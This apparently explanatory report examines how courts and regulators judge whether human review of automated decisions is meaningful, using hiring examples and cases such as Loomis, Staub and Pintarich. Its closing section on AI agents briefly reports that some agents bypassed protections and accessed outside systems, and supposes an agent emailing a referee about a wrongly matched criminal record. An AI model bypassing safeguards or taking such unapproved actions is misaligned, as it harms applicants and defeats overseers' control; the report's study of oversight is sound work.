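Samples for each reviewer are often tiny. If a company has 20 managers and plants three mistakes for each, it gets 60 results. If the managers catch half of the mistakes, it could be that each manager catches about half, or that ten catch everything and ten catch nothing. A manager who misses all three might still have a true catch rate of up to 63%, so the company would have little basis for disciplining her. The lender has a similar problem even with 800 applications, because the 95% confidence interval for its 5-point rise runs from about 0.4 to 9.6 points.

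A tool may also change before a trial of it is finished. The Dane County trial began in 2017, but Griffin and colleagues didn't publish their summary until January 2024, partly because they followed each case for two years. The score came from a fixed formula based on nine facts about the person's age and criminal history, so the result still applied to the tool when it was published. A developer that updates its hiring software every few months would have replaced the tested version long before the result came out. A test with planted mistakes doesn't require a two-year wait, but the company would still have to repeat it after each significant update, since a new version may make different mistakes or explain them more persuasively.

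Even a perfect test would give only the reviewer's average. Suppose a manager reviewing applications catches 45 of 60 planted mistakes, or 75%. She may catch 95% in the morning and 55% late in the afternoon, so an applicant whose file she opened at half past five would be wrong to assume she had a 75% chance of catching a mistake in it. A court would have to decide what the average proves about that applicant. If the auditor records the time of each planted case, he can report the afternoon rate separately, but his estimates will be rougher with only 30 cases in each half of the day, and he still won't know whether she was paying attention when she reached that one file.

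## What can be proved about one past decision in court?

A manager who catches 75% of planted mistakes may still have missed a real one in a particular applicant's file. Suppose that applicant sues the hiring company, asking the court to find that her rejection was a solely automated decision and to award her compensation for the interview she didn't get. The court has to find out what the manager did with her file to decide whether the rejection was solely automated. Compensation also depends on what would have happened if the company had handled the file properly.

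A rejected applicant can prove that the company broke the rules and still get no compensation for the missed interview. Suppose the manager approved her rejection without reading her file, but she lacked a driving licence that the job required. She would not have got an interview even if the manager had read it. A good applicant can also miss out on an interview when the company follows the rules, because a careful manager may read the file and misjudge it.

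The two claims need different evidence. If the manager had the file open for only two seconds, the log may be enough to prove that she didn't weigh it. But it won't help the court decide whether the applicant deserved an interview.

### What should have happened instead

Courts usually start with the *but-for* test, under which a fault caused a loss if the loss would not have happened without the fault. They make exceptions for cases like the two merging fires, but a rejected applicant will normally have to meet this test.

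To apply it, the court imagines that the company acted lawfully, keeps everything else the same and works out whether the applicant would have got her interview. The result depends largely on which lawful conduct the court imagines. The applicant will argue that someone should have read her file before the rejection went out. The company may reply that it could have automated the rejection lawfully, if one of the exceptions in Article 22 applied, and offered her a review on request. She would then have to show that she would have asked for a review and that it would have succeeded. If one applicant in 20 asks and one review in five succeeds, an average applicant's chance of an interview falls from 20% on the applicant's argument to 1% on the company's.

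Both versions keep the tool. The company may lawfully show its manager a recommendation, so the fair comparison is with a manager who saw the recommendation and still weighed the file. A blind second review only approximates this comparison.

### Who has to prove what

Under Article 5(2) of the GDPR, a company must be able to show that it complies with the regulation's basic principles, which include lawfulness and fairness. In *Humans in the GDPR and AIA governance of automated and algorithmic systems*, Lazcoz and de Hert (2022) argue that the main purpose of human intervention is to help the company comply and show that it complies. They also want companies to use data protection impact assessments, which are written analyses of a system's risks, to keep checking whether the intervention is meaningful.

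The Amsterdam court's 2023 treatment of Uber's fraud team fits this view. Article 5(2) may not formally shift the burden of proof in every claim, because its duty refers to the general principles and national courts apply their own rules of evidence.

The burden is different for compensation. Article 82 gives anyone who has suffered damage as a result of an infringement a right to compensation, so the applicant has to show that she suffered damage and that the breach caused it. The company can escape liability by proving that it was in no way responsible for the event that caused the damage. It doesn't have to prove that the applicant would have failed anyway, so she has to prove what a proper review would have done, although the company holds most of the evidence.

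Article 82 also covers non-material damage such as distress. An applicant who is upset that nobody read her application may not need to show that she would have got the interview. She would still have to separate this distress from her disappointment at being rejected, which she might have felt even after a careful review.

### When 160 people lose an interview and nobody can prove it

English and American civil courts generally require a claimant to show that her account is more likely than not true, which means a probability above 50%.

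Suppose that this time the hurried manager approves all 800 rejections. Independent experts then review the files blind and would have advanced 20% of the applicants to an interview. If their review is a good approximation of a proper one, 160 people missed an interview because the manager didn't review the files properly. But an applicant who knows only that she was one of the 800 can show just a 20% chance that she was among the 160. If all 800 sue separately with this evidence, they all lose, unless the court treats a lost chance as a loss in itself, as some courts do in some kinds of cases.

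The rule can also let too many applicants win. If the experts would have advanced 60% of the 800 applicants, each could show a 60% chance of advancing. All 800 would then win, including the 320 whom a proper review would have rejected.

An applicant can strengthen her case by showing that she belongs to a smaller group with better prospects. Suppose, for example, that the tool misread the foreign degrees of 50 applicants, and the experts would have advanced 45 of them.

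| Applicants | Number | Advanced by the experts | Chance for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign degree misread | 50 | 45 | 90% |
| Everyone else | 750 | 115 | About 15% |
| All | 800 | 160 | 20% |

The 50 can now show that they probably lost an interview, though five of them did not lose one. The other 115 people who did lose one are worse off than before. A claimant has even stronger evidence if the experts reviewed her own file and would have advanced her, though the company can dispute that evidence if her file was borderline.

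An applicant may also be able to prove that she lost an interview without being able to prove that she lost a salary. If the company interviews 60 people and hires five, and she is typical of those interviewed, a 90% chance of an interview gives her about a 7.5% chance of being hired.

### The probability of necessity

The computer scientist Judea Pearl defined a quantity that matches the but-for test closely. The *probability of necessity* is the probability that an outcome would not have happened without a supposed cause, given that both the cause and the outcome did happen. For the applicant:

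PN = P(a proper review would have advanced her | she had a hurried review and was rejected)

The condition after the bar is needed because the court already knows that the manager rejected this applicant after a hurried review. The court therefore needs a figure for people in that position rather than the average effect of hurried reviews on all applicants.

A randomised trial can put limits on this probability. Suppose an employer randomly gives half its applications a hurried review and the other half a proper one. Out of every 100 applications, the hurried review rejects 60 and the proper review rejects 40. A proper review would have advanced at least 20 (33%) of the 60 people whom the hurried review rejected. It could have advanced all 60 if the two reviews advanced entirely different people. The probability of necessity is therefore between 33% and 100%.

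As with the lender's trial, giving a single figure requires assuming that changes go only one way, so that a proper review never rejects someone a hurried review would accept. This is doubtful, because a careful manager may notice a missing qualification that a hurried one overlooks. The applicant can therefore rely only on the lower limit, which exceeds 50% if hurried reviews reject people more than twice as often as proper ones.

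This explains why the 800 have such difficulty. A proper review would have rejected 80% of them anyway, and a hurried review can't reject twice that many. The range shrinks to exactly 20% because the hurried manager advanced nobody.

Ordinary records can mislead badly if the employer didn't assign the reviews at random. Suppose 10 of 50 applicants were rejected after a proper review, and 40 of another 50 were rejected after a hurried one. If the groups were alike, at least 75% of those 40 would have been accepted after a proper review. But if a separate trial shows that proper reviews of all 100 would have produced 40 rejections, only 10 of those come from the properly reviewed group, so the other 30 must come from the hurried group.

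A proper review would therefore have advanced 20 people in the hurried group. The hurried manager advanced at most 10 of those 20, so between 10 and 20 of the 40 applicants she rejected would have succeeded. This puts the probability of necessity between 25% and 50%. It is lower than 75% because the employer had sent the weaker applicants to the hurried manager.

Few claimants will have such data, because the employer would need to have run a trial on similar applicants, with a similar tool, before anyone sued.

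### What the reviewer says afterwards

The manager could testify that she would have rejected the applicant anyway. *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), a Wisconsin Supreme Court case about sentencing, shows how much weight a court may give such a statement.

Prosecutors said Eric Loomis drove the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. The sentencing judge received a report from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending. COMPAS rated Loomis high on all three of its risk scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, his record under supervision and the risk tools. The sentences came to 11 years, six in prison and five under supervision.

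Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing because the judge had considered the scores. The judge refused, saying that he had used COMPAS to corroborate his findings and that the sentence would have been "exactly the same" without it. The Wisconsin Supreme Court relied on this explanation when it upheld the sentence. It concluded that the judge had given the tool little or no weight, although he had mentioned it among his reasons when he imposed the sentence.

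There are good reasons to believe the judge. He knew his own reasoning better than anyone else did, and his other reasons were on the transcript before Loomis challenged the sentence. The scores also depended largely on criminal history, which the judge already knew. The COMPAS report listed 12 arrests and at least five returns to custody while on parole, so a high score can't have surprised him much. Loomis's lawyer acknowledged that he wouldn't have challenged the same sentence if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS.

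But the judge made the statement while defending his own decision, and nobody could check it against a sentence he had chosen before seeing the score. He also said that the score had reinforced his view of the other factors. A person who becomes more confident that someone is dangerous may choose a longer sentence without noticing why. The judge probably would have ruled out probation anyway, but the score may have added a few months to the sentence.

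In the Dane County trial, the score changed an estimated 5% or more of bail decisions, which gives some sense of how often a judge's statement that the score made no difference could be false. The judge there could perhaps have said this truthfully of many individual cases, but not of all of them. The 5% figure can't be applied to Loomis, which concerned sentencing rather than bail.

The Wisconsin court also required judges who use COMPAS to explain which other factors independently support the sentence. This safeguard is useful, but it doesn't prove that the score had no effect on the sentence. Loomis faced up to 17 and a half years, and the same crime and record might have supported eight years as well as 11. Chief Justice Roggensack, who agreed with the result, wrote separately that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. In ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*,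 the law professor Christopher Slobogin doubted that judges could follow such limits in practice, since a high score makes a minimum sentence much less likely, all else being equal.

A defendant in Wisconsin has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that the judge relied on an improper factor. That standard is higher than "more likely than not", and it is very hard to meet when the judge denies relying on the factor and nobody recorded his view without the score.

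The hiring manager's testimony would be weaker than the judge's. The judge had held a hearing for one defendant and explained the sentence in court. If the manager spent 4.5 seconds on each of 800 files, she probably can't remember this one. She could read it now and say she would reject the applicant, but that would be a new decision, made knowing that her employer is being sued. A note from the original review, or a blind decision by someone else, would be better evidence.

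### When a public body says the result would have been the same

In English judicial review, courts examine whether public bodies acted lawfully. Section 31(2A) of the Senior Courts Act 1981, quoted in *Making a difference* (Green and Rowlands, 2026), requires the High Court to refuse a remedy if it considers it "highly likely" that the outcome for the applicant would not have been substantially different without the unlawful conduct. The court can disregard this rule for reasons of exceptional public interest.

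The section wouldn't apply to the hiring company, which isn't a public body. But suppose a council had refused 800 applications for housing support using the same tool and a reviewer who approved all its outputs. Unlike a claimant seeking compensation, the council would have to persuade the court that a proper review would very probably have led to the same refusal.

| Chance that a proper review would have changed the result | Compensation on the balance of probabilities | Effect of section 31(2A) |
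|---|---|---|
| 2% | Fails | The court probably has to refuse a remedy |
| 20% | Fails | Uncertain, since the section sets no percentage |
| 40% | Fails | The court can probably grant a remedy |
| 60% | Succeeds, if she proves the rest of her claim | The court can grant a remedy |

The 40% row resembles a case about the London Borough of Bromley, which had closed an adult education centre without consulting the people who used it. Solicitors Journal's *R (BUJ) v London Borough of Bromley* reports that the Court of Appeal considered it possible and perhaps probable, but not highly likely, that the centre would have closed even with consultation. The court quashed the closure, and the users didn't have to prove that consultation would have saved the centre.

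Public bodies also need evidence for their claims about what would have happened. In an immigration case, the trial judge found that the Home Secretary had treated herself as bound when the law gave her a choice, which lawyers call fettering her discretion. He still refused a remedy because he thought it highly likely that the result would have been the same (UK Human Rights Blog, *Substantially Different*, 2026). The Court of Appeal disagreed in *Hippolyte* (2025). According to Jackson, in *The “highly likely” test under s.31(2A) of the Senior Courts Act*, this was the first time an appeal court had reversed a refusal made on this ground.

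Administrative Court Blog's *First appellate reversal of “no substantial difference” finding* (2025) concludes that a public body normally needs a witness statement to meet the test, and that courts are less likely to find the test met for some legal errors than for others. If a reviewer never exercised her discretion, the council may well struggle to meet the test, because nobody knows how she would have exercised it. If she says in a witness statement that she would have refused anyway, the court has to assess it with the same caution as the judge's statement in *Loomis*.

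### When an independent review breaks the chain

In American employment law, the *cat's paw* doctrine covers a decision-maker who acts on somebody else's prejudice. The name comes from a fable in which a monkey persuades a cat to pull chestnuts out of a fire. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011).

Vincent Staub was a hospital angiography technologist who also had military duties. Linda Buck, a human resources executive, dismissed him after his supervisors complained to her. Employer Law Report's *Supreme Court Upholds Cat's Paw Liability* (2011) recounts that a jury found his military status had been a motivating factor and awarded him $57,640. A federal appeals court overturned the verdict because Buck had relied on more than the supervisors' advice.

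The Supreme Court reversed that ruling by eight votes to none. It held that an employer is liable if a supervisor, out of hostility to the military, acts with intent to harm the employee's position and that act is a proximate cause of the employment decision. A proximate cause is one closely enough connected to a result for the law to attach responsibility to it. Ogletree Deakins' *Decisionmaker’s Lack Of Discriminatory Motive Is Not Essential* notes that the court declined to adopt a fixed rule that the decision-maker's own investigation always protects the employer.

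An investigation can still keep a supervisor's bias from counting as a legal cause of a dismissal. But Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *The Supreme Court Adopts a Proximate Cause Test for Cat's Paw Discrimination* explains that the supervisor's biased report may remain a cause if the investigator takes it into account without finding that the dismissal was entirely justified apart from the supervisor's recommendation.

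Suppose the hiring tool unfairly marks down applicants who have done military service. The manager reads one such applicant's file for two minutes, gives some weight to the low score and rejects him. She probably took a meaningful part in the decision, so the rejection may not be solely automated. By analogy with *Staub*, though, her reading wouldn't remove the effect of the bias unless she found enough reason to reject him without the score. The lack of a required licence would be enough, but she would have no such reason if the case was close and the score tipped the balance.

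The analogy is seriously limited because the *Staub* rule requires a supervisor who is hostile and intends the harm, and software has no motives. An applicant might be able to show that a person designed or used the tool to exclude people like him, but otherwise he would need a different legal basis. *Staub* is still useful for how it treats the review, because the court looked for an independent justification and did not assume that a second person's involvement was enough.

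### Can there be a decision if nobody reached a conclusion?

The Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) raises a more basic problem about the manager's click. Joseph Pintarich owed about $1.16 million in tax debt, including some $335,000 in interest, and asked the tax office to cancel the interest. An officer entered information into a template for bulk letters and sent the result without reading it. In the letter, the office agreed to accept $839,115.43 by a certain date, in terms that appeared to cover the whole debt. Pintarich borrowed money from his bank and paid on time.

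The tax office later maintained that it had never decided to cancel the interest. The officer testified that he had reached no conclusion on the request, partly because he wrongly believed he lacked the authority to grant it. A note he wrote before the letter supported his testimony, since it stated that Pintarich should pay the tax while the office considered the interest.

Two of the three judges agreed with the tax office. They accepted that the natural reading of the letter favoured Pintarich, but held that a decision to cancel the interest required both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act expressing it. The officer had sent the letter without reaching a conclusion about the interest. Campbell (2018) reports in *Automated ATO ‘decision’ letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails* that the High Court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018.

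Justice Kerr dissented. He thought official decisions were rapidly ceasing to require human mental processes, because government departments already used automated systems to make decisions in bulk. He would have examined whether the officer was acting within the office's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand the letter as a decision. Otherwise, he warned, officials could disown a decision by later saying it didn't match what they had been thinking.

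On the majority's approach, the hurried manager's click is an outward act, but she may have reached no conclusion about an applicant whose file she never opened. The company could answer that she reached a single conclusion, that all 800 rejections should stand. If a court rejected that answer, an applicant might argue that nobody has decided her case and that she is still under consideration. That argument would be an ambitious use of a ruling about one Australian tax power, and the majority accepted that its general account of a decision might not suit every legal issue.

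The requirement can also hurt the person it seems to protect. Pintarich wanted the letter to count as a decision, but the tax office relied on what its own officer had been thinking to avoid being bound by it. Article 22 gives people extra rights when human judgement is missing, whereas in *Pintarich* its absence meant that he lost the benefit of a letter he and his bank had relied on.

### Getting hold of the records

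A claimant can't prove much without the company's evidence. Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people a right to know whether an organisation has made a solely automated decision about them and, at least in those cases, to receive "meaningful information about the logic involved".

The main recent ruling is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. An Austrian court held that Dun & Bradstreet owed her a better explanation, but the city authority responsible for enforcing that decision found that the firm had already done enough. The customer challenged this before the Administrative Court in Vienna, which appointed an expert to say what she should receive. His list included the data about her, the mathematical formula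 and the value assigned to her for each factor. He also listed the scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation.

Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* summarises the right as one to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied. The EU court didn't require the company to hand over the algorithm. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. Austrian law had generally ruled out access where it would compromise a trade secret. Lawyers Week's *CJEU C-203/22 Dun & Bradstreet Austria* reports that the EU court found such a general exclusion incompatible with the GDPR.

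This helps someone who wants to understand a score, but it doesn't give her the records of a human review. The Vienna expert's list contained nothing about a reviewer. Lazcoz and de Hert point out that people have no specific right to be told about the human whose involvement takes a decision outside Article 22. The rule is also circular in practice, because the right to an explanation clearly applies if the decision was solely automated. A company can therefore refuse to explain by saying that a manager decided, even when the applicant wants the explanation to test that claim. Under SCHUFA, she has a stronger claim to an explanation if a separate agency's score effectively determined the decision.

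The applicant can ask for a copy of her personal data, which may well include any note the manager wrote about her. Once she has sued, she can ask the court to order the company to disclose more, though national rules on this vary widely. She can also complain to the data protection authority, which can use Article 58 to obtain all the information it needs for its work. A complaint may be the most practical way to reach the review records if she can't afford a lawsuit.

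She would need to ask for more than her own file, because the court can't tell how long the review took if the log shows only that the manager approved her rejection at 11:42 and seven seconds. It can tell if the log also shows that the manager approved the previous rejection four seconds earlier and hundreds of others in the same hour. The company can remove the other applicants' names before disclosing the times, and a list of times is much less likely to contain a trade secret than a scoring formula.

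The two 2025 rulings that bear most directly on evidence are *Dun & Bradstreet*, which concerned the explanation of a score, and *Hippolyte*, which concerned a government department's evidence about what it would have decided. Neither involved an order to produce a reviewer's logs, so an applicant who asks for the logs would have to argue from the general rules on disclosure and accountability. Asking early reduces the risk that the company will have deleted them.

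## Would a different rule work better?

The outcome test depends on something that didn't happen, so several alternative rules rely on things an organisation can record or test in advance.

### Requiring a procedure

A process standard would set rules for how the hiring company runs its review, regardless of what would otherwise have happened. The manager would record her own view before seeing the tool's recommendation, read at least the full application and write down her reasons. The company would have to protect her if she disagreed with the tool.

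An inspector can check most of this from the company's files. At least one requirement also seems to help. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, cites experiments in which people worked better with an algorithm after making a preliminary decision of their own. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, wants companies to set standards for reviewers' qualifications and to assess their performance. She points out that the GDPR makes the company responsible for its reviewers but sets no quality requirements for their decisions.

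A company can comply with this rule on paper. The hurried manager can type "reject" 800 times before the recommendations appear, then paste the same reason into every file. Because she receives only files the tool has proposed to reject, her first answer will always match the tool's, which looks like independent agreement.

The company could mix in the 200 applicants the tool kept. A manager who typed "reject" every time would then contradict the tool 200 times, and somebody would notice. But this compares her answers with something outside the procedure, so it brings back part of the question the process standard was meant to avoid. It also takes longer, since 1,000 files at three minutes each take 50 hours.

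Some requirements are hard to check. *Automation bias in the AI Act* discusses the difficulty of enforcing the Act's requirement that developers help overseers stay aware of automation bias. According to Green, the bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify the output. Protected dissent is also hard to check, since a company can publish a no-penalty policy and still promote whoever clears the queue fastest. Meeting a process standard is therefore much weaker evidence that a review worked than breaking one is that it failed.

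### Measuring reliance

A reliance standard is based on how heavily the outcome depended on the system's output, as in the EU court's SCHUFA ruling. A company can't satisfy it just by giving the manager more training or a better "reverse" button. The standard also covers the expert who has all the power she needs to change the outcome but defers to the system.

The same court had used similar language in *La Quadrature du Net*, a case on the automated analysis of phone and location data. The court said that a measure against someone can't rest "solely and decisively" on an automated result, and that somebody must first re-examine the individual case by non-automated means (quoted in Adams-Prassl, 2025, *Should we ban automated decisions?*).

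However, heavy reliance on a good tool is sensible. Green finds a contradiction in *Loomis*, where the Wisconsin court valued risk scores because they could improve sentencing, but upheld the sentence because the score hadn't changed it. A tool can only improve decisions by changing some of them. If the law treats reliance as a fault, it penalises the organisations whose tools are most worth relying on.

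Reliance is also hard to measure. Green cites experiments in which judges, law students and laypeople gave risk more weight in simulated cases after seeing a risk score. People can do this without realising it, so a reviewer's own account of how much she relied on the output is weak evidence.

These problems matter less if reliance only triggers duties. A lender that relies heavily on a score could owe the applicant an explanation and a way to challenge the score, without anyone having to conclude that the loan officer did her job badly.

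### Presuming that the decision was automated

Lawmakers could instead presume that a decision was automated whenever an organisation used a tool's output, and let the organisation prove otherwise. The organisation chose the tool, employs the reviewer and holds the logs, while a rejected applicant usually has only the rejection letter. The Amsterdam court's approach to Uber was close to this.

The presumption would probably be correct fairly often in hiring, judging by the ICO's recruitment findings. The ICO's draft impact assessment also refers to inconsistent implementation of meaningful human involvement.

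Suppose 100 employers use hiring tools. Sixty have nominal reviewers and 40 have real ones, but none has records that could show which kind it has. The rules on automated decisions would cover none of these employers if applicants had to prove that a decision was automated, and all 100 if employers had to prove that it wasn't. Putting the burden on employers classifies 60 of them correctly instead of 40, and the 40 it gets wrong could have kept better records.

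The harm from those mistakes depends on their legal consequences. In Britain, a careful employer that failed to prove its case would mostly owe applicants information and a review on request. Under the EU's Article 22, it might have had no legal ground for the decision. The presumption is therefore easier to defend under the British rules.

Small organisations are a harder problem. Suppose a bakery owner gets 15 applications through a job site that ranks them, and she reads all 15 but has no log to prove it. A large employer with a compliance department can assemble an impressive file about a mediocre review. The presumption could easily apply to the bakery owner but not to the large employer.

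Exempting small firms would solve this but would hurt their applicants, for whom a rejection is just as serious. A better rule would accept simpler evidence, such as one line of notes about each applicant, and require the job site to supply a basic log.

The presumption would also encourage employers to watch their reviewers. To prove that a manager read the files, a company might record every document she opened and how long she kept it open. Reviewers are workers, and Adams-Prassl (2026), in *Regulating AI at Work*, proposes prohibiting some forms of worker monitoring. A presumption also settles only who has to produce the evidence, so the law would still need one of the other standards to define what the employer must prove.

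### Testing the oversight before use

Green thinks rules about individual reviewers are the wrong starting point. He examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, including laws, proposals and guidance documents, and sorted them into three approaches.

| Approach | Number | Green's main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict "solely" automated decisions | 20 | On its wording, any nominal reviewer avoids the rule |
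| Emphasise human discretion | 14 | People often override good advice and follow bad advice |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | The policies don't define it precisely, and its usual ingredients don't reliably help |

Rules for human oversight usually require reviewers to have the authority to disagree, understand the algorithm and consider all the relevant information. Green argues that many reviewers already have this authority but use it badly, and that explanations can increase their trust in wrong outputs. In one example, London police officers judged live facial-recognition matches correct three times as often as they were.

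He also argues that human oversight protects the people who chose the system from blame. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a wrong facial-recognition match, the technology companies blamed the human operators. The police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, although he had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Better investigators might have prevented that arrest, but they did not decide to use such a system.

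Green proposes that a public agency should have to do the following before it uses an algorithm for important decisions:

1. Show in writing that the use is appropriate, given how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. Some uses would be banned outright, however accurate the algorithm.
2. Test whether people can oversee it, starting with laypeople in a laboratory and then with practitioners.
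3. Publish the results and get approval from the public or an elected body. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires its departments to get the City Council's approval for surveillance technology.
4. Keep monitoring the oversight after adoption.

If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. If it needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm can do most of the deciding. In between, people should keep deciding unless rigorous research shows that the algorithm helps.

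Green found no policy that required agencies to test how people and an algorithm work together before using the algorithm. The hiring company could run such a test with seeded cases before buying its tool. If its managers caught only 5% of the planted mistakes, the company would know before rejecting anyone that the managers were a poor safeguard.

The evidence about human reviewers is more mixed than Green's overall conclusion suggests. He acknowledges that the Allegheny workers overrode many of the tool's errors, and later results from Dane County don't show the score outperforming the judge. This is a reason to test each arrangement rather than assume that oversight always works or always fails.

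A laboratory test is limited because volunteers don't have a queue of 800 files or a manager waiting for them. An approved process can still produce a wrong result for one applicant, who needs some way to challenge it. Green's proposal concerns government, so lawmakers would have to find a substitute for public approval before they could apply the proposal to the hiring company.

### Distrusting the overseers

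In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, Laux (2023) accepts much of Green's argument but adds that some goals are hard to test. People can agree that fewer deaths are better, but often disagree about what makes a decision fair. A written justification can then give an illusion of certainty.

Laux's own approach borrows from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that democracies earn trust by building distrust into their institutions. Elections and independent courts, for example, rest on the assumption that officials may fail. Laux makes the same assumption about overseers, who may lack competence or have bad incentives. His six principles are meant mainly for public bodies, but the hiring company could apply them roughly as follows.

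| Principle | What the company might do |
|---|---|
| Justification | Produce evidence that its managers can catch mistakes |
| Periodical mandates | Change its outside auditor every few years |
| Collective decisions | Have several managers judge difficult files |
| Limited competence of institutions | Avoid giving one auditor control over every check |
| Justiciability and accountability | Let applicants appeal, and accept liability for failures |
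| Transparency | Publish how the review works and how well it performs |

The principles can conflict. A new auditor is less likely to depend on the company for repeat business, but knows less about its systems.

Laux thinks two people are almost always too few to gain competence by combining their judgements. A simple calculation supports him. Suppose each manager catches 75% of wrong rejections and reverses 5% of correct ones. If either of two managers can reverse a rejection, they catch 94% of the wrong ones but reverse almost 10% of the correct ones. Three managers who vote by majority catch 84% and reverse fewer than 1%, so they do better than one manager on both counts. This assumes the managers make mistakes independently, which is doubtful if all three see the same score first.

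The outcome test is still part of this scheme. Laux separates overseers with "counterfactual influence", who could have made the initial output different, from those who can only correct it later. He uses the distinction to decide what checks each role needs, and a company gets no exemption for having the first kind of overseer.

### Has the right to a human decision failed?

*The Right to a Human Decision*, a paper by the Oxford law professor Jeremias Adams-Prassl, concludes that the right in Article 22 has failed on all counts, from ensuring accuracy to protecting dignity. He wants the law to involve people before, after and above the loop.

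In his 2025 outline, "before" means the people affected help shape the system, "after" means they can challenge individual decisions, and "above" means regular reviews of the system's overall effects. He argues that one rule can't suit consumer finance, healthcare and employment, because it would be either too vague to apply consistently or too detailed to make sense everywhere.

At the hiring company, a higher-level review could reveal that the tool misreads foreign degrees, a pattern that a manager who sees one file at a time might never spot. Consulting staff beforehand might show that the job doesn't need a driving licence. Neither step requires anyone to work out what the manager was thinking.

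Letting people challenge a decision afterwards protects them less than it seems to. Green points out that it leaves the work to people the decision has already harmed, many of whom don't know they can object. If the tool misreads 40 files and one applicant in 20 asks for a review, only about two of those files will be reviewed. The reviewer can also rubber-stamp the original decisions, so the law still has to define a real review.

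Adams-Prassl would keep some targeted bans, such as one on automatically dismissing workers. The EU's Platform Work Directive, which covers people who find work through apps, already requires a human being to take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate their accounts. Tech Policy Press' *Lessons from regulating automated management* defends this approach because a person can soften the treatment of workers an algorithm has unfairly labelled as bad actors. Targeted bans cover fewer cases than Article 22, but if someone in an office clicks "deactivate" on every driver the system flags, a court will still have to decide whether a human being took those decisions.

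There is also a case for keeping the general right. In *Removing the Right to Human Review*, Open Rights Group credits Article 22 with securing remedies for unfair automated decisions and sees it as a base for further laws. Lazcoz and de Hert called it an "unenforceable second-class right" in 2022. The 2026 fine on Uber weakens the claim that the right is unenforceable, although Uber has appealed and the authority found no human intervention at all. The right looks more useful against companies with no human reviewer than against those with a poor one.

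### When software takes thousands of actions

AI agents make it harder to say which decision a rule should examine. National Law Review's *UK regulator launches call for evidence on agentic AI* (2026) quotes the ICO's definition, which covers language-model-based systems that use tools and memory to complete a task with some autonomy. An agent may also set intermediate goals for itself.

Suppose the hiring company replaces its tool with an agent that takes 12 actions for each of 1,000 applicants, such as checking a qualification, searching public records or emailing a referee. Approving all 12,000 actions at ten seconds each would take 33 hours, and ten seconds is rarely enough to judge an action properly. If each action has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the agent will make at least one mistake for about 11% of applicants.

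Suppose that in the third action the agent finds a criminal record belonging to someone else with the applicant's name. The agent emails a referee about it and then recommends rejection. The manager sees a plausible summary and approves. She could have reversed the rejection, but had no obvious reason to. Even if she had reversed it, the referee would still have received the email. Her review therefore passes the outcome test for the rejection but fails it for the email, and both matter to the applicant.

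The ICO recognises much of this in its call for evidence of October 2026. TLT's *The ICO's Agentic AI Call For Evidence* (2026) reports the ICO's concern that inaccurate information or bias may spread through the chain and affect later decisions. According to Legal 500, the ICO expects organisations to assess the whole workflow, and warns that human input at one point won't necessarily be meaningful involvement. It wants people involved at "critical moments" and logs that let an organisation reconstruct what happened. But when an agent chooses its own route, the company may learn only afterwards which moment was critical.

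Clyde argues in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* (2021) that an organisation with enough people to review every decision faithfully wouldn't need automation. This is too strong for a tool that makes one recommendation per applicant, because the tool may detect things the reviewer misses, but it is close to right for 12,000 separate actions.

Rules set in advance can replace some human review. The ICO mentions giving an agent access only to what it needs, limiting its tools and requiring human approval for high-risk actions. It also suggests registering each agent to an owner, with a set purpose and permissions. For actions such as emailing third parties, a firm limit is better than approval by a tired reviewer. If the software can't send those emails, no one has to catch them, and an auditor can test the restriction directly.

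Limiting what the agent can do doesn't settle whether an applicant's career gap matters, though. If the company forbids the agent to send rejections, somebody still has to judge the applications, and that may be the hurried manager. Permissions also cover only the situations people anticipated when they wrote them, and approval thresholds tend to apply to each action separately, so an agent could take 12 harmless-looking steps that together exclude someone.

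They also work only if the agent can't get around them. The ICO has made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute after reports that some agents bypassed protections and accessed outside systems. The ICO's call for evidence has closed, and Malcolm (2026) says in an ICO blog post, *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*, that the resulting guidance is due in spring 2027.
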